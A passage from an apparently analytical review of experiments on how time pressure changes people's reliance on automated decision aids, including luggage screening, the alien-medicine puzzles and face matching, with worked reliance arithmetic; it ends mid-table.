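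The weighted average assumes that people who agree with the aid keep their answer, so it leaves out cases where they switch away from it. Choosing the opposite of advice that is right 60 per cent of the time is right only 40 per cent of the time, so participants who stopped doing this when hurried may have gained, even though the advice was poor. The 2009 drone experiment found the reverse with an unreliable aid.

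The thesis therefore supports the account's claims that people follow better advice more and tend to follow advice more when hurried. It casts doubt on the claim that hurry makes people follow a good automated aid more, although its aid was 80 per cent reliable, well below the 95 per cent in Rice's later experiment. The thesis is a single student project that no journal has peer reviewed, so it deserves limited weight. It also compares sources across two different groups of people, probably fewer than 40 in each. Another student thesis, *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, found no significant effect of source or time constraint on how often people took advice about risky choices. It imposed the time constraint only in the second half of the session, so practice could have masked an effect.

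### Telling a good aid from a poor one

If people followed only aids better than themselves, time pressure would do much less harm. But even people who aren't hurried adjust their reliance on an aid too little, so they gain less from a better one than they could. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 participants did a detection task of varying difficulty with aids of varying reliability. Their use of the aid was furthest from optimal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, because they did not increase their reliance enough. Bartlett and McCarley had earlier found, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, that aids of 85 and 96 per cent reliability did improve people's discrimination.

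Deadlines make this problem worse. They make the task harder, so people should depend more on a good aid, but they also weaken the evidence that an aid is good. People who receive no feedback can judge an aid only by how often they disagree with it. In the example with independent errors, an unhurried person disagrees with the 95 per cent aid on 18.5 per cent of trials and with the 65 per cent aid on 39.5 per cent. A hurried person disagrees with them on 32 and 44 per cent, because many of the disagreements now come from the person's own mistakes. The hurried person would need three to four times as many trials to tell the aids apart this way.

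If the person and the aid find the same items hard, the person can disagree less often with a worse aid than with a better one. In the extreme case, where their errors overlap as much as possible, the hurried person disagrees with the 65 per cent aid on only 5 per cent of trials and with the 95 per cent aid on 25 per cent, so the worse aid would seem more trustworthy.

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), some participants could earn a bonus for correct answers within a time limit, while others could earn a bonus without the limit or faced a deduction for errors. Pressure improved people's ability to rely on the advice appropriately under some conditions and reduced it under others.

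To decide whether to follow the aid, people need to know both its reliability, r, and their own accuracy, h, at the speed they have to work. With an aid that is 80 per cent reliable, they should follow it if a hurried look makes them right 70 per cent of the time, but not if it makes them right 90 per cent of the time. People are unlikely to know which of these applies to them. The reliability figure must also come from items like the ones they will judge, since an aid tested on easy images will do worse on cluttered ones.

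Feedback after each trial can show people how accurate they and the aid are, provided it reports whether the aid and the person's own first answer were each right. People who learn only that the final answer was correct can't tell whether to credit the aid or their own judgement. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) used mammograms and moving dots in *Adapting to the algorithm*, and report that comparisons of accuracy promote the use of a decision aid. Liu and colleagues, whose students did not know how reliable the software was, proposed telling one group beforehand and giving feedback after each trial, to test both remedies.

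When an aid is good, people need many trials to learn its reliability from feedback. Over 20 trials, a 95 per cent aid will make about one error and a 65 per cent aid about seven, a difference most people would notice. An 85 per cent aid will make about three, and luck can easily hide the difference between one and three. The break-even reliability in the invented example was 91 per cent, so a hurried person would have to tell an 85 per cent aid from a 95 per cent one to know whether following it helps.

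## Does it matter whether the advice comes before or after the person's own look?

The arithmetic in the previous section treats every disagreement with the aid alike, but people may respond differently depending on whether they have already given an answer. Someone who sees the advice first can look at the image with the aid's answer in mind, or barely look at all, while someone who has already answered has to decide whether to change their mind.

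Two research groups have tested both orders under time pressure. With X-ray images of luggage, people who had an aid did worse under a short time limit only when the advice came first. With logic puzzles, the order made little difference to accuracy, but hurried people repeated more of the aid's errors when they saw its advice first.

### Luggage screening

Rieger and Manzey (2022; published online 2020) report two laboratory experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Participants screened X-ray images of luggage without an aid, with a highly reliable aid or with a less reliable one. Each had 4.5 seconds to inspect some images and 9 seconds to inspect others. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before the inspection. In the second, participants inspected the image, saw the advice, and then made their final decision.

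When the advice came first, people did worse under the shorter limit whether or not they had an aid. When it came second, only the people without an aid did worse. Rieger and Manzey conclude that an aid can reduce the harm from time pressure, but only if its advice follows the person's own assessment.

The shorter limit did not improve overall performance in either experiment, so at best people avoided a loss. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have alone. By contrast, in the 2009 experiment that Tunstall and Rice summarise, hurried people with a highly reliable aid did as well as the aid or better.

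The weighted average suggests how an aid could protect people without helping them beat their unhurried selves. With the same symbols as before, and the subscripts 1 and 2 for ample time and hurry, the accuracy that an aided person loses to time pressure is

(1 − q₁)(h₁ − h₂) − (q₂ − q₁)(r − h₂)

The first term is the part of the person's own loss of accuracy that carries over to the final answers. The second is the accuracy they regain by giving way to the aid more often, which works only if the aid is more accurate than the hurried person. Suppose that the shorter limit lowers someone's unaided accuracy from 85 to 75 per cent, and that they give way on 40 per cent of disagreements at both speeds. They lose 6 points with an aid instead of 10 without one. The aid's reliability doesn't affect the 6-point loss, because time pressure lowers only the person's accuracy. If the aid were 95 per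 cent accurate and they gave way on 60 per cent of disagreements when hurried, instead of 40, they would lose only 2 points.

This could explain why even the less reliable aid seemed to protect people when the advice came second. It also means the protection may have been partial, since an experiment can easily miss a loss of 2 points, or even 6.

The advice-first result is harder to explain. People followed the aid at least sometimes, so it should have reduced their loss in performance when the advice came first too. Perhaps it did, but by too little to detect, or perhaps people who saw the advice first still relied mostly on their own hurried inspection. The luggage experiment that Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey published in 2021 also gave the advice first, and its hurried participants likewise did worse than unhurried ones and followed the aid no more often.

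Rieger and Manzey varied the order only between experiments, so any other difference between the experiments could have contributed to the contrast. An experiment that randomly assigned people to one order or the other would be better evidence.

### Medicines for aliens

Swaroop and colleagues made that random assignment in their medicine puzzles, where each sick alien came with its own list of rules. In one puzzle the alien was thirsty, vomiting and bloated, with a migraine and brain fog. Under one rule, brain fog leads to low blood pressure. Under another, an alien with a migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure needs tranquillisers. Vitamins were also valid under a different chain of rules, but they accounted for fewer symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, a valid but inferior one 0.5, and a wrong one 0.

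The aid recommended the best medicine on 60 per cent of puzzles, the inferior one on 20 per cent and a wrong one on 20 per cent. Always accepting its answer would have scored 0.70 on average. It gave a one-line reason for each recommendation, naming an intermediate symptom such as low blood pressure.

One group of participants had no aid, a second saw the advice together with the puzzle, and a third saw it only after giving a first answer, which they could then change. For the fourth, "mixed" group, the computer picked one of these three arrangements at random for each puzzle.

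The screen showed two timers. The one for each puzzle started at a recommended 60 seconds, turned orange and then red as time ran out, and continued into negative numbers. People who received advice after giving a first answer got a fresh 20 seconds to reconsider. Nobody had to stop when the puzzle timer reached zero, so it was a reminder to hurry rather than a deadline.

The researchers measured overreliance as the share of puzzles with a wrong or inferior recommendation on which the person's final answer matched the aid's.

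In the first experiment, every participant worked both with and without timers. When the advice came first, overreliance was 51 per cent without timers and 56 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .13). To prevent timed work from affecting later untimed work, each of the 316 participants in the second experiment did a single 20-minute session, either with timers throughout or without any.

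| Second experiment | Average score, no timers → timers | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | not applicable |
| Advice first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Mixed | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

Without timers, the three aided groups did not differ reliably in score, speed or overreliance. With timers, people who saw the advice first were quicker than those who answered first, and they overrelied more (p = .04). They also overrelied more than people who saw the advice first without timers (p = .008).

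Time pressure raised overreliance by 18 points among people who saw the advice first and by 8 points among people who answered first. The 10-point difference between these increases could well be due to chance, since its standard error, calculated from the published ones, is between 8 and 9 points. The evidence is better for the simpler claim that, among people under time pressure, those who see the advice first repeat more of its errors than those who answer first.

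The extra overreliance lowered the average score surprisingly little. The aid's recommendation was flawed on only 40 per cent of puzzles, and on half of those it was the inferior medicine, which still earned half a point. If overreliance rose by 18 percentage points on both kinds of flawed recommendation, and every extra copied answer replaced a perfect one, the average score would fall by about 0.05. It fell by 0.03, the same as among people who answered first.

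People who saw the advice first also got through more puzzles. At 41 seconds each, they would finish about 29 in 20 minutes, while people who saw it after giving a first answer, at 55 seconds each, would finish about 22. Multiplying by the average scores gives roughly 22 points for the first group and 17 for the second. A hurried person without an aid would score about 14. These are rough figures from group averages, but they agree with Swaroop and colleagues' conclusion that showing advice first gives hurried people the better tradeoff between accuracy and time. Where each error does serious harm, the score per puzzle would matter more than the total.

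### Mixing the two orders

Swaroop and colleagues expected people to rely more on advice that they received only some of the time. Earlier researchers had found this and called it the scarcity effect. To test it, they compared the puzzles on which the mixed group saw the advice first with the puzzles of people who always saw it first.

Without timers, the mixed group overrelied more on those puzzles (p = .001), but with timers the difference was not significant. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that time pressure had already raised overreliance and that scarcity added nothing to it. They say scarcity might still have an effect under milder time pressure than they used.

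The first experiment does not fit this neatly. Its mixed group had the highest average overreliance of the three aided groups, both without timers (59 per cent) and with them (65 per cent), and with timers it scored lower than the other two. These averages combine both orders of advice, so they do not test the scarcity effect directly, and everybody in that experiment had worked both with and without timers. Still, the claim that mixing matters only when people have time comes from the second experiment alone.

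Results from the mixed group also suggest that order may matter more for some people than for others. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into halves that overrelied more and less. Among the heavier overreliers working under the timers, accuracy on hard puzzles was 55 per cent when the advice came first and 70 per cent when they had to answer before seeing it. Those who overrelied less were about equally accurate either way. The mixed group with timers had only about 45 people, half of them heavier overreliers, and the researchers present the analysis as exploratory.

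### Why the puzzles and the luggage came out differently

In both studies, answering before seeing the advice protected hurried people. Seeing the advice first gave no protection in the luggage task, but in the alien puzzles it protected people as much as answering first did. All the aided groups in the second alien experiment, with or without timers, scored above the aid's own 0.70, whereas luggage screeners mostly scored below theirs.

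The most likely reason is that a puzzle answer is easy to check. All the rules are on the screen and the aid's explanation shows where to start, so a hurried person can test the recommended medicine instead of working through all five. The aid saves luggage screeners much less time. They can stop early if it signals a target and they find it, but if it signals none, they can check only by searching the whole bag, as they would without the aid.

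A quick check can confirm that a medicine is valid without showing that it is the best one. Swaroop and colleagues included the inferior medicines partly for this reason, expecting people to accept them more readily than wrong ones.

The type of time pressure also differed. The alien doctors could spend less time on easy puzzles to leave more for difficult ones, but the screeners had 4.5 seconds per image and could not carry time over.

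### What a hurried person can skip

Someone who sees the advice first can copy it without searching, or search only until they find something that fits it. In the alien experiment, when hurried, people who saw the advice first cut their time per puzzle by 46 per cent, while people who had to answer first cut theirs by 30 per cent.

Someone who answers before seeing the advice can't skip the search entirely, although they can do it badly. They may still not reconsider their answer, because keeping it takes no effort, whereas changing it means weighing the advice and perhaps looking again.

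Psychologists call the influence of the first information on a person's judgment **anchoring**. Swaroop and colleagues describe an account in which people start from an anchor, adjust away from it with effort, and stop adjusting sooner when they are short of time. When the advice comes first, the aid's answer is the anchor, so time pressure should make people follow the aid more. When the person answers first, their own answer is the anchor, so time pressure while they reconsider should make them follow the aid less.

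Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately limited the time people had for a first answer and for a final one. Participants did spatial reasoning and counting tasks, answering alone before they saw an AI system's suggestion and gave a final answer. They were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had longer for the final answer. The effect of having less time for the first answer depended on the task. Participants tended to stick to their first answers.

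Time pressure can therefore have opposite effects within a single trial. A short first look gives people more occasions to switch, as Hua and colleagues noted in their face-matching study, which also put the advice second. Having little time to reconsider makes them less likely to switch. Swaroop and colleagues limited both stages, to 60 seconds and then 20, and did not test them separately, so the modest rise in overreliance among people who answered first may combine two opposing effects. Rieger and Manzey limited the time for inspecting the X-ray. If their participants had enough time afterwards to weigh the advice, that could partly explain why those who had an aid did not do detectably worse when it came second.

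Order matters a little even without time pressure. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check X-ray images of dogs for 33 possible findings, with no time limit. Eleven saw the AI system's assessment together with the image, and the other eight made a provisional diagnosis first. Final diagnoses matched the system on 91 per cent of findings in the first group and 89 per cent in the second. The second group revised only 70 of its 10,560 provisional judgements, or about 5 per cent of those that disagreed with the system. It was slightly less accurate than the first group, and the system was more accurate than both.

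The extra step did not make them slower, either. The median time per image was 139 seconds for those who diagnosed first and 152 seconds for the others, but individuals varied so much that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

### Why a first answer is the better measure of following

When the advice comes first, the experimenter can measure how often people agree with the aid but not how often they switch to its answer. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, call this a fundamental ambiguity of the arrangement. It affects the overreliance figures in the alien experiments, which compare the final answer with the aid's whether the advice came before or after the person's own look. Hurried people without an aid scored only 0.51, so when hurried people with an aid chose the flawed medicine it recommended, some of those choices were probably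 their own mistakes.

If people answer before they see the advice, the experimenter can directly measure q from the weighted average. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's reliance level as q, the probability that they choose the AI's recommendation given that it differs from their own answer.

Guo and colleagues also distinguish two ways of losing accuracy. People can follow the aid too often or too rarely, or follow it about as often as they should but on the wrong trials.

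An experiment in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* shows why it helps to record people's first answers when they are under time pressure. People judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, then saw the AI's advice and gave a final answer. In one condition, they earned a bonus only if they were right within 30 seconds. Under this time limit, people who also received an explanation of the advice written by a language model corrected a smaller share of their wrong first answers when the advice was right, and kept a smaller share of their right first answers when it was wrong. Their total switching could have stayed much the same while its quality fell, and an experimenter could not have detected this without their first answers.

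Each person judged only eight reviews under the time limit, and the advice was wrong on four of them. In a statistical model of all the conditions, time pressure had no clear effect on how often people corrected wrong answers, but it was associated with keeping fewer right ones.

Researchers can estimate how often people follow advice even without a first answer to compare. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, the system flagged a finding only when its confidence was at least 60 per cent. Findings just above and just below that threshold should be almost equally visible in the X-ray, so a jump in reporting at the threshold is probably due to the flag. The jump was 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the flags from the start and 11 among those who diagnosed first. The second group rarely changed a diagnosis after seeing the flags, so part of their jump, and presumably part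 of the first group's, must have some other cause, which makes the difference between the groups more informative than either jump alone.

In one experiment by Tejeda and colleagues, people sorted blurred pictures into 16 categories, with an aid's advice beside the picture in some blocks and no advice in others. A statistical model used the unaided blocks to estimate each person's skill and each picture's difficulty. From these, it estimated what each person would have answered alone on the aided trials, and so how often they switched. The estimates closely tracked the switching that the researchers observed directly in a second experiment, where people answered before seeing the advice.

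The core of the method is simple. If a person is right alone on a share h of trials, and right on a share p of the trials where the aid is also right, then

q = (p − h) / (1 − h)

A person who is right 85 per cent of the time alone and 91 per cent of the time with correct advice follows that advice in .06/.15, or 40 per cent, of the cases where their own answer differs from it. To use this method in a deadline experiment, researchers need unaided trials at each time limit, because the deadline changes h, the person's accuracy without advice.

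But collecting a first answer changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. People tend to stick with their first answer, as the radiologists did, so a switching rate from an experiment that gives the advice second probably understates how often the same people would adopt the advice if they saw it before looking. Hurried participants who know that advice is coming may also give a careless first answer to save time, which would make the aid seem more persuasive than it is. Experimenters can check for this by comparing first answers with those of people who work under the same time limit and never receive advice.

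## What do people stop examining when time is short?

In their 2021 luggage experiment, Rieger and colleagues recorded how much of each X-ray a participant uncovered before answering. This let them distinguish people who searched the whole bag before accepting the aid's all-clear from people who barely looked, even though both pressed the same key.

Rieger and colleagues randomly assigned 48 novices to a limit of five or ten seconds per bag. Everyone screened 120 bags with the 85 per cent reliable aid and 120 without it. Three people in the five-second group either never responded or decided without uncovering anything in the second half of the session. The researchers excluded them, leaving 24 people with ten seconds and 21 with five.

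### Searching through a small window

The X-ray of the whole bag appeared for a fifth of a second and then turned grey. Participants used the mouse to move a frame over the grey area and saw only the part of the X-ray inside it. The frame was about a quarter of the image's width and height, so it showed about one-sixteenth of the image, enough for a whole gun or knife. Each part turned grey again when the frame moved away.

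**Search amount** is the share of the image a participant had uncovered by the end of a trial. The bags did not fill the image, so even a thorough searcher had no reason to uncover all of it. For this reason, only the differences between conditions are very informative.

The window removes peripheral vision, which people normally use to decide where to look next. Rieger and colleagues doubt that this affects their conclusions, since people find it hard to identify objects at the edge of their vision anyway. But the window probably slows the search, which would make five seconds a tighter limit than it would be with the whole bag in view.

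### More misses than false alarms

The separate averages for target bags and empty bags are calculated from the overall means and the differences that Rieger and colleagues report.

| | Ten seconds | Five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on bags with a target | 94.3% | 84.9% |
| Correct on empty bags | 86.5% | 82.5% |
| Correct overall | 90.4% | 83.7% |
| Sensitivity (d_a) | 2.81 | 1.96 |
| Response criterion (C) | −0.244 | −0.048 |
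| Time to a correct answer, target bags | 3.1 s | 2.4 s |
| Time to a correct answer, empty bags | 6.5 s | 4.0 s |

Hurried people missed about 15 targets in 100 instead of 6, which lowered their accuracy on bags with a target by 9.4 percentage points. They also raised about 17 false alarms per 100 bags without a target instead of 13, a loss of 4.0 points. The difference between the two losses was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

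The shift in the criterion was significant (p = .010). Both values of C are negative, so neither group was conservative in absolute terms. The unhurried group was biased towards answering "target", and the hurried group had almost no bias.

The aid slightly lowered participants' accuracy, from 88.3 per cent of bags without it to 86.3 per cent with it (p = .012). All of the loss came on empty bags, where participants repeated some of the aid's false alarms and accuracy fell from about 87 to 83 per cent. On bags with a target, accuracy stayed at 90 per cent, even though the aid flagged 58 of the 60.

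### Why the search ends sooner on empty bags

Rieger and colleagues took their predictions from the **serial self-terminating model** of visual search, in which a person checks one object at a time and stops on finding the target. If there is no target, the person has to check every object to be sure.

Suppose a bag holds 20 objects and each takes 0.3 seconds to check. If the bag contains no target, a complete search takes 6 seconds. If it contains a target that is equally likely to be any of the 20 objects, the search takes 3.15 seconds on average, because the person checks an average of 10.5 objects before stopping. Now suppose a time limit allows only 16 checks.

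- On an empty bag, the person checks 16 objects instead of 20.
- On a bag with a target, they check 10 on average instead of 10.5, because they usually find the target before the limit matters.
- They miss the target in 20 per cent of bags, whenever it is among the last four objects.

A deadline can cause many misses while hardly changing how much people examine on bags with a target. This fits the mouse record, in which people uncovered 47.2 per cent of the image on empty bags and 27.2 per cent on bags with a target. The gap was 22.7 points with ten seconds and 16.8 with five. Rieger and colleagues conclude that time pressure reduced how much people searched on empty bags but not on target bags. If both groups uncovered about 27 per cent of the target bags, they uncovered roughly 50 per cent of the empty ones with ten seconds and 44 per cent with five.

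Hurried people also moved the window faster. On empty bags they uncovered 13.8 per cent of the image per second, against 9.3 for the unhurried group, and on target bags 15.6 against 13.4. Rieger and colleagues attribute the extra misses on target bags to people trying to cover the same area in less time. The example suggests that stopping early would cause misses even if nobody moved faster.

Stopping early can't explain the extra false alarms, though, because checking fewer objects should produce fewer of them. If each harmless object had a 1 per cent chance of looking like a weapon, someone who checked 20 objects would raise a false alarm on 18 per cent of bags without a weapon, compared with 15 per cent for someone who checked only 16. Hurried people probably also took less care in judging the objects they did see.

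Eye-tracking experiments help separate these two kinds of error. El Iskandarani and Riggs describe an X-ray study by McCarley (2009) in which people under time pressure looked at fewer places, for less time and with longer jumps between them. Once they had looked straight at a target, they recognised it just as well as without the pressure, which suggests that most of their extra misses were targets they never looked at. In their own experiment, El Iskandarani and Riggs asked people to find a named object in a virtual living room, with either a three-second limit or none. The limit lowered accuracy by nearly 11 points. People with the limit looked at each object for about 25 milliseconds less, and took 83 milliseconds less to confirm the target after first seeing it.

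El Iskandarani and Riggs also found that comparing search times can mislead. Hurried searches looked about half a second shorter than unhurried ones, but the difference disappeared when the comparison included only successful searches that took less than three seconds. The deadline had mostly removed the hard searches from the record without making the others quicker. The 4.0 seconds for hurried people on empty bags in the luggage experiment has the same weakness, because it leaves out every bag on which the countdown ran out. The search amounts include those bags, so they are safer evidence for early stopping.

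### The unlikely places

Hurried people skipped parts of the bag selectively. In each half of the session, one quarter of the image contained 70 per cent of the targets. Participants received no hint about this but could learn it as they went along.

People given ten seconds found targets equally often in the usual quarter and elsewhere. Those given five seconds found targets 4.8 percentage points more often in the usual quarter than elsewhere (p = .021 for the difference between the groups). Judging from their average on target bags, they found roughly 86 per cent of the targets in the usual quarter and 81 or 82 per cent of the others.

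Time pressure may not have changed how people searched, although Rieger and colleagues suggest that it makes people search by rules of thumb. Both groups found targets faster in the usual quarter, as they would if they tended to look there first whatever their limit. People with ten seconds then had time to check the rest of the bag, and people with five sometimes didn't. Looking in the likely place first does no harm unless the search ends before an unusual hiding place is examined.

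### How to score an unanswered bag

Some of the extra misses may come from the rule that an unanswered bag counted as "no target". Hurried people presumably ran out of time more often, so the rule would raise their misses, lower their false alarms and make their criterion look more conservative even if they judged the bags as before.

Even a modest number of timeouts would matter. Suppose the five-second group ran out of time on 6 per cent of target bags and 15 per cent of empty ones, and the ten-second group never did. The table's figures would then mean that, among the bags they answered, the five-second group found 90.3 per cent of the targets and raised false alarms on 20.6 per cent of the empty bags. Their criterion would be −0.24, the same as the ten-second group's. Their accuracy would be 4 points lower than the ten-second group's on target bags and 7 points lower on empty ones, which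 reverses the published pattern.

Calculated from the group averages with s = 0.5, sensitivity (d_a) is 2.7 for the unhurried group and 1.9 for the hurried one. Without the supposed timeouts, the hurried figure would rise to about 2.2, leaving about two-thirds of the loss.

These invented timeout rates are plausible. Participants were right on 87.3 per cent of all trials, but only 73.7 per cent had a response time that Rieger and colleagues could use. Nearly 14 per cent of trials therefore counted as correct without a usable time. About 2 points of this could come from a participant who always let the countdown run out on empty bags and was excluded from the response-time analysis. The rest must be other unanswered empty bags, or answers that took less than 0.75 seconds or more than 9.25. The invented timeouts on empty bags would make up only 3.5 per cent of all trials.

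The rule may be reasonable, though, because someone who searched until the last second and found nothing would most likely have answered "no target" if pressed. In that case the program recorded what they thought, and the shift in the criterion is real. Rieger and colleagues interpret the shift to mean that hurried people demanded stronger evidence before calling something a weapon. But it could also occur because a search that stops early ends in "no target" by default, however weak the evidence the person would have accepted.

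Participants also knew that letting the countdown run out counted as answering "no target". Pressing the key early could not improve their accuracy, and searching until the countdown ended would have been safer. Yet on the empty bags they answered correctly, hurried participants pressed the key after 4 seconds on average. Perhaps the countdown made them uneasy, or they wanted to finish the session sooner.

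*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019) also counted an unanswered bag as "no target", but with less risk, because few people would need the full 20 seconds it allowed. When the limit is short, experimenters could report unanswered trials separately and analyse the results with and without them. Rieger and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone could do this for their experiment.

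### Why hurried people did not depend on the aid more

Rieger and colleagues found no interaction between time pressure and the aid on any measure. Time pressure reduced accuracy and sensitivity by about as much with the aid as without it, and the aid did not reduce searching any more when people were hurried than when they were not. The study therefore found no sign that people depend more on an aid when they are short of time.

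Participants did use the aid. Without it, they uncovered 22.0 points more of a bag without a target than of a bag with one; with the aid, the difference was 18.0 points. The difference in response time also shrank, from 2.8 to 2.3 seconds. An all-clear apparently led people to stop searching sooner, but the effect was about the same at both speeds.

Forty-five people are too few to rule out a small increase in dependence. The exclusions could also have hidden an increase, because a hurried person who decides without uncovering anything may be accepting the aid's answer unchecked, which is the behavior the experiment was meant to detect. At most three of the excluded people fit that description, and excluding them would matter only if they had the aid in the second half of the session.

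Participants' ratings show no sign that time pressure increased their trust in the aid. In the questionnaire results published by Rieger and colleagues, hurried participants rated the aid's usefulness at 2.68 on a four-point scale, against 3.15 in the unhurried group, and its reliability at 2.43 against 2.73. The gap in usefulness is a little more than twice its standard error, and the gap in reliability is less than twice.

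Rieger and colleagues offer several reasons why their result differs from that of Rice and his co-authors. One is that the earlier experiments imposed much stronger time pressure, which may have left people no choice but to depend on the aid. Rieger's five-second limit was long enough to find many targets, since hurried people found them in 2.4 seconds on average, but it still reduced their sensitivity by nearly a third. On a standard workload questionnaire, hurried participants rated the time demand at about 17 without the aid and 18 with it, against 12 in the unhurried group, on a scale that usually ends at 20. If people depend more on the aid only under harsher limits than this, then the extra dependence comes from having almost no time to look, and feeling rushed is not enough to cause it.

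They also point out that the task was fairly easy. Novices with less than an hour's experience were right on 88 per cent of bags without help. The experiment used only 32 bags, rotated and shown with and without a weapon, so each participant saw the same bag seven or eight times. Tunstall and Rice found that hurried people gain less from an aid when targets are easy to find, so the easy task could plausibly explain the missing gain.

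Rieger and colleagues suggest that participants were right not to depend too much on the aid, since it was no better than they were. This is clearly true for unhurried people, who were right on about 91 per cent of bags without the aid, while the aid was right on 85 per cent. For hurried people, it depends on the measure. If the aid lowered both groups' accuracy by the same 2 points, hurried people alone were right on nearly 85 per cent of bags, the same as the aid. But the aid's sensitivity was 2.59 and theirs was 1.96, so the aid was better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones. Its accuracy was lower than it could have been because it flagged so many safe bags.

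A hurried person could have benefited from this by accepting every all-clear and examining only the flagged bags. Of the aid's 46 all-clears, 44 were right. If the person judged the 74 flagged bags with the hurried group's usual accuracy, and their errors were independent of the aid's, they would be right on about 89 per cent of all bags. They would raise about 3 false alarms instead of 10 or 11, but would miss about 11 of the 60 targets instead of 9. An airport might reasonably reject that trade-off.

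The aid's quality therefore explains why the deadline brought no gain, but it explains less well why people didn't depend on the aid more. In the 2009 drone experiment by Rice and colleagues, time pressure lowered performance with an unreliable aid, which suggests that hurried people followed it even when it was poor. Participants in the luggage experiment would also have had to notice that the aid was no better than they were, yet their only feedback was their own percentage of correct answers after each block.

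### A better aid and a simulated medical image

Rieger and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how a more accurate aid would have changed their results. Rieger and Manzey (2022; in print 2024) tested a highly reliable aid in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*. Participants searched for target letters in a simulated medical image, with or without the aid, again uncovering the image with the mouse.

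*A global and local perspective of interruption frequency* (2022), an experiment from the same university department, illustrates such a task, though it included no aid. Each image contained ten white letters on a background with the statistical texture of a mammogram. Either all ten were Fs, or one was an E. Volunteers need no medical knowledge, so they can do the task after a few minutes' practice, but they still have to inspect the image piece by piece.

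Every participant in the medical search study worked under both high and low time pressure. The pressure varied from trial to trial in one experiment and from block to block in the other. People can't settle into a hurried way of working when the pressure changes between trials, but a whole block under one limit gives them time to find a routine, such as leaving most decisions to the aid.

In both experiments, time pressure reduced sensitivity when people worked without the aid, but not when they had it. The aid therefore prevented this loss even when people had no chance to settle into a routine.

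This differs from the luggage result, most likely because of the aid's reliability. Other explanations are possible, since the material also differed and the same people worked under both levels of pressure. In the luggage experiments with limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds, Rieger and Manzey found protection even with the less reliable aid, provided the advice came after people had inspected the bag.

Even so, people may not have followed the aid much more when hurried. In the previous section's example, a person who deferred to the aid in 40 per cent of disagreements at both speeds lost less accuracy when hurried than they would have without it. To lose none with a 95 per cent reliable aid, they would have to defer in 70 per cent of disagreements when hurried. If an experiment finds no measurable loss, people may have followed the aid much more, or only slightly more and lost too little accuracy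 to detect.

The mouse record shows that people searched less under time pressure and also when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey conclude that participants followed the aid without thoroughly checking its recommendations. The reduction with the aid is good evidence for this, because the aid didn't limit anyone's time. The reduction under time pressure is weaker evidence, because a short limit cuts a search short with or without an aid.

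Unlike the hurried people in Rice's experiments, participants with the aid were less sensitive than the aid alone at every level of time pressure, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. With the aid, though, hurrying did not make them worse at finding the target. People who had more time uncovered more of the image but were no better at finding it.

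## Do hurried people accept more of the aid's mistakes?

If hurried people check the aid's advice less thoroughly, as the mouse record suggests, they should accept more of its mistakes. In the alien puzzles, hurried people who saw the advice first did choose more of the flawed medicines that the aid recommended. They would probably have made some of those mistakes without the aid, but they gave no answer before seeing the advice, so their choices don't show which ones.

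The face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues makes it easier to separate the two, because each of its 129 participants answered once alone and then again with that answer shown on screen beside the verdict of the 92.3 per cent reliable aid. Everyone saw 26 pairs of faces at each of three time limits (two, five and ten seconds), and the experimenters rotated which pairs went with which limit.

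### A larger gain after a shorter look

Participants were more accurate after the advice at every limit, and they gained most after the shortest look. Hua and colleagues report the final accuracy at each limit and the average of the first and final accuracies. The first accuracies in the table are calculated from these two figures.

| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First accuracy (derived) | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
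| Final accuracy | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Gain, in points | 14.8 | 13.8 | 12.2 |
| Trials on which people switched | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |

The gain depended on the time limit (p = .007). It was reliably larger after two seconds than after ten, while the five-second gain did not differ reliably from either. The same pattern appeared in the area under the curve, a measure of sensitivity that also takes people's confidence into account. It is the chance that a randomly chosen pair showing one person gets a higher "same" rating than a randomly chosen pair showing two people, so .5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

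The advice therefore made up for part of the accuracy people lost by having a short look. Their accuracy was 4.8 points lower with two seconds than with ten before the advice, and 2.2 points lower after it. But even with ten seconds, their final accuracy was more than 12 points below the aid's.

### Did they follow it more readily?

The results of *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* support its title in one sense, because people switched to the aid's answer on more trials after a shorter look at the faces. But their first answers were also worse after a shorter look, so they disagreed with the aid more often and had more chances to switch. The question is whether they switched in a larger share of those disagreements.

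The earlier estimates were 45 per cent of disagreements after two seconds and 42 per cent after ten, and the same calculation gives 46 per cent after five. This calculation assumes that people's first answers were equally accurate on the pairs the aid got right and those it got wrong.

That assumption is wrong, though correcting it changes little. Over the whole experiment, participants saw a wrong verdict on 774 trials and switched to it on 138 of them, which lowered their accuracy on those trials by 17.8 points. Hua and colleagues also give the falls as proportions of first accuracy, and these average about 40 per cent. This implies that first accuracy on these trials was about 44 per cent, well below the 65 per cent for the task as a whole. With that figure, people disagreed with the aid somewhat less often and gave way somewhat more often when they did.

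A third estimate needs no assumption about how the person's errors and the aid's overlap. If people give way equally often to right and wrong advice, their gain is q(r − h), so q is the gain divided by the difference between the aid's accuracy and their own. After two seconds, for example, q is 14.8 divided by 29.5, or about 0.50.

| Share of disagreements in which people gave way | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
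|---|---|---|---|
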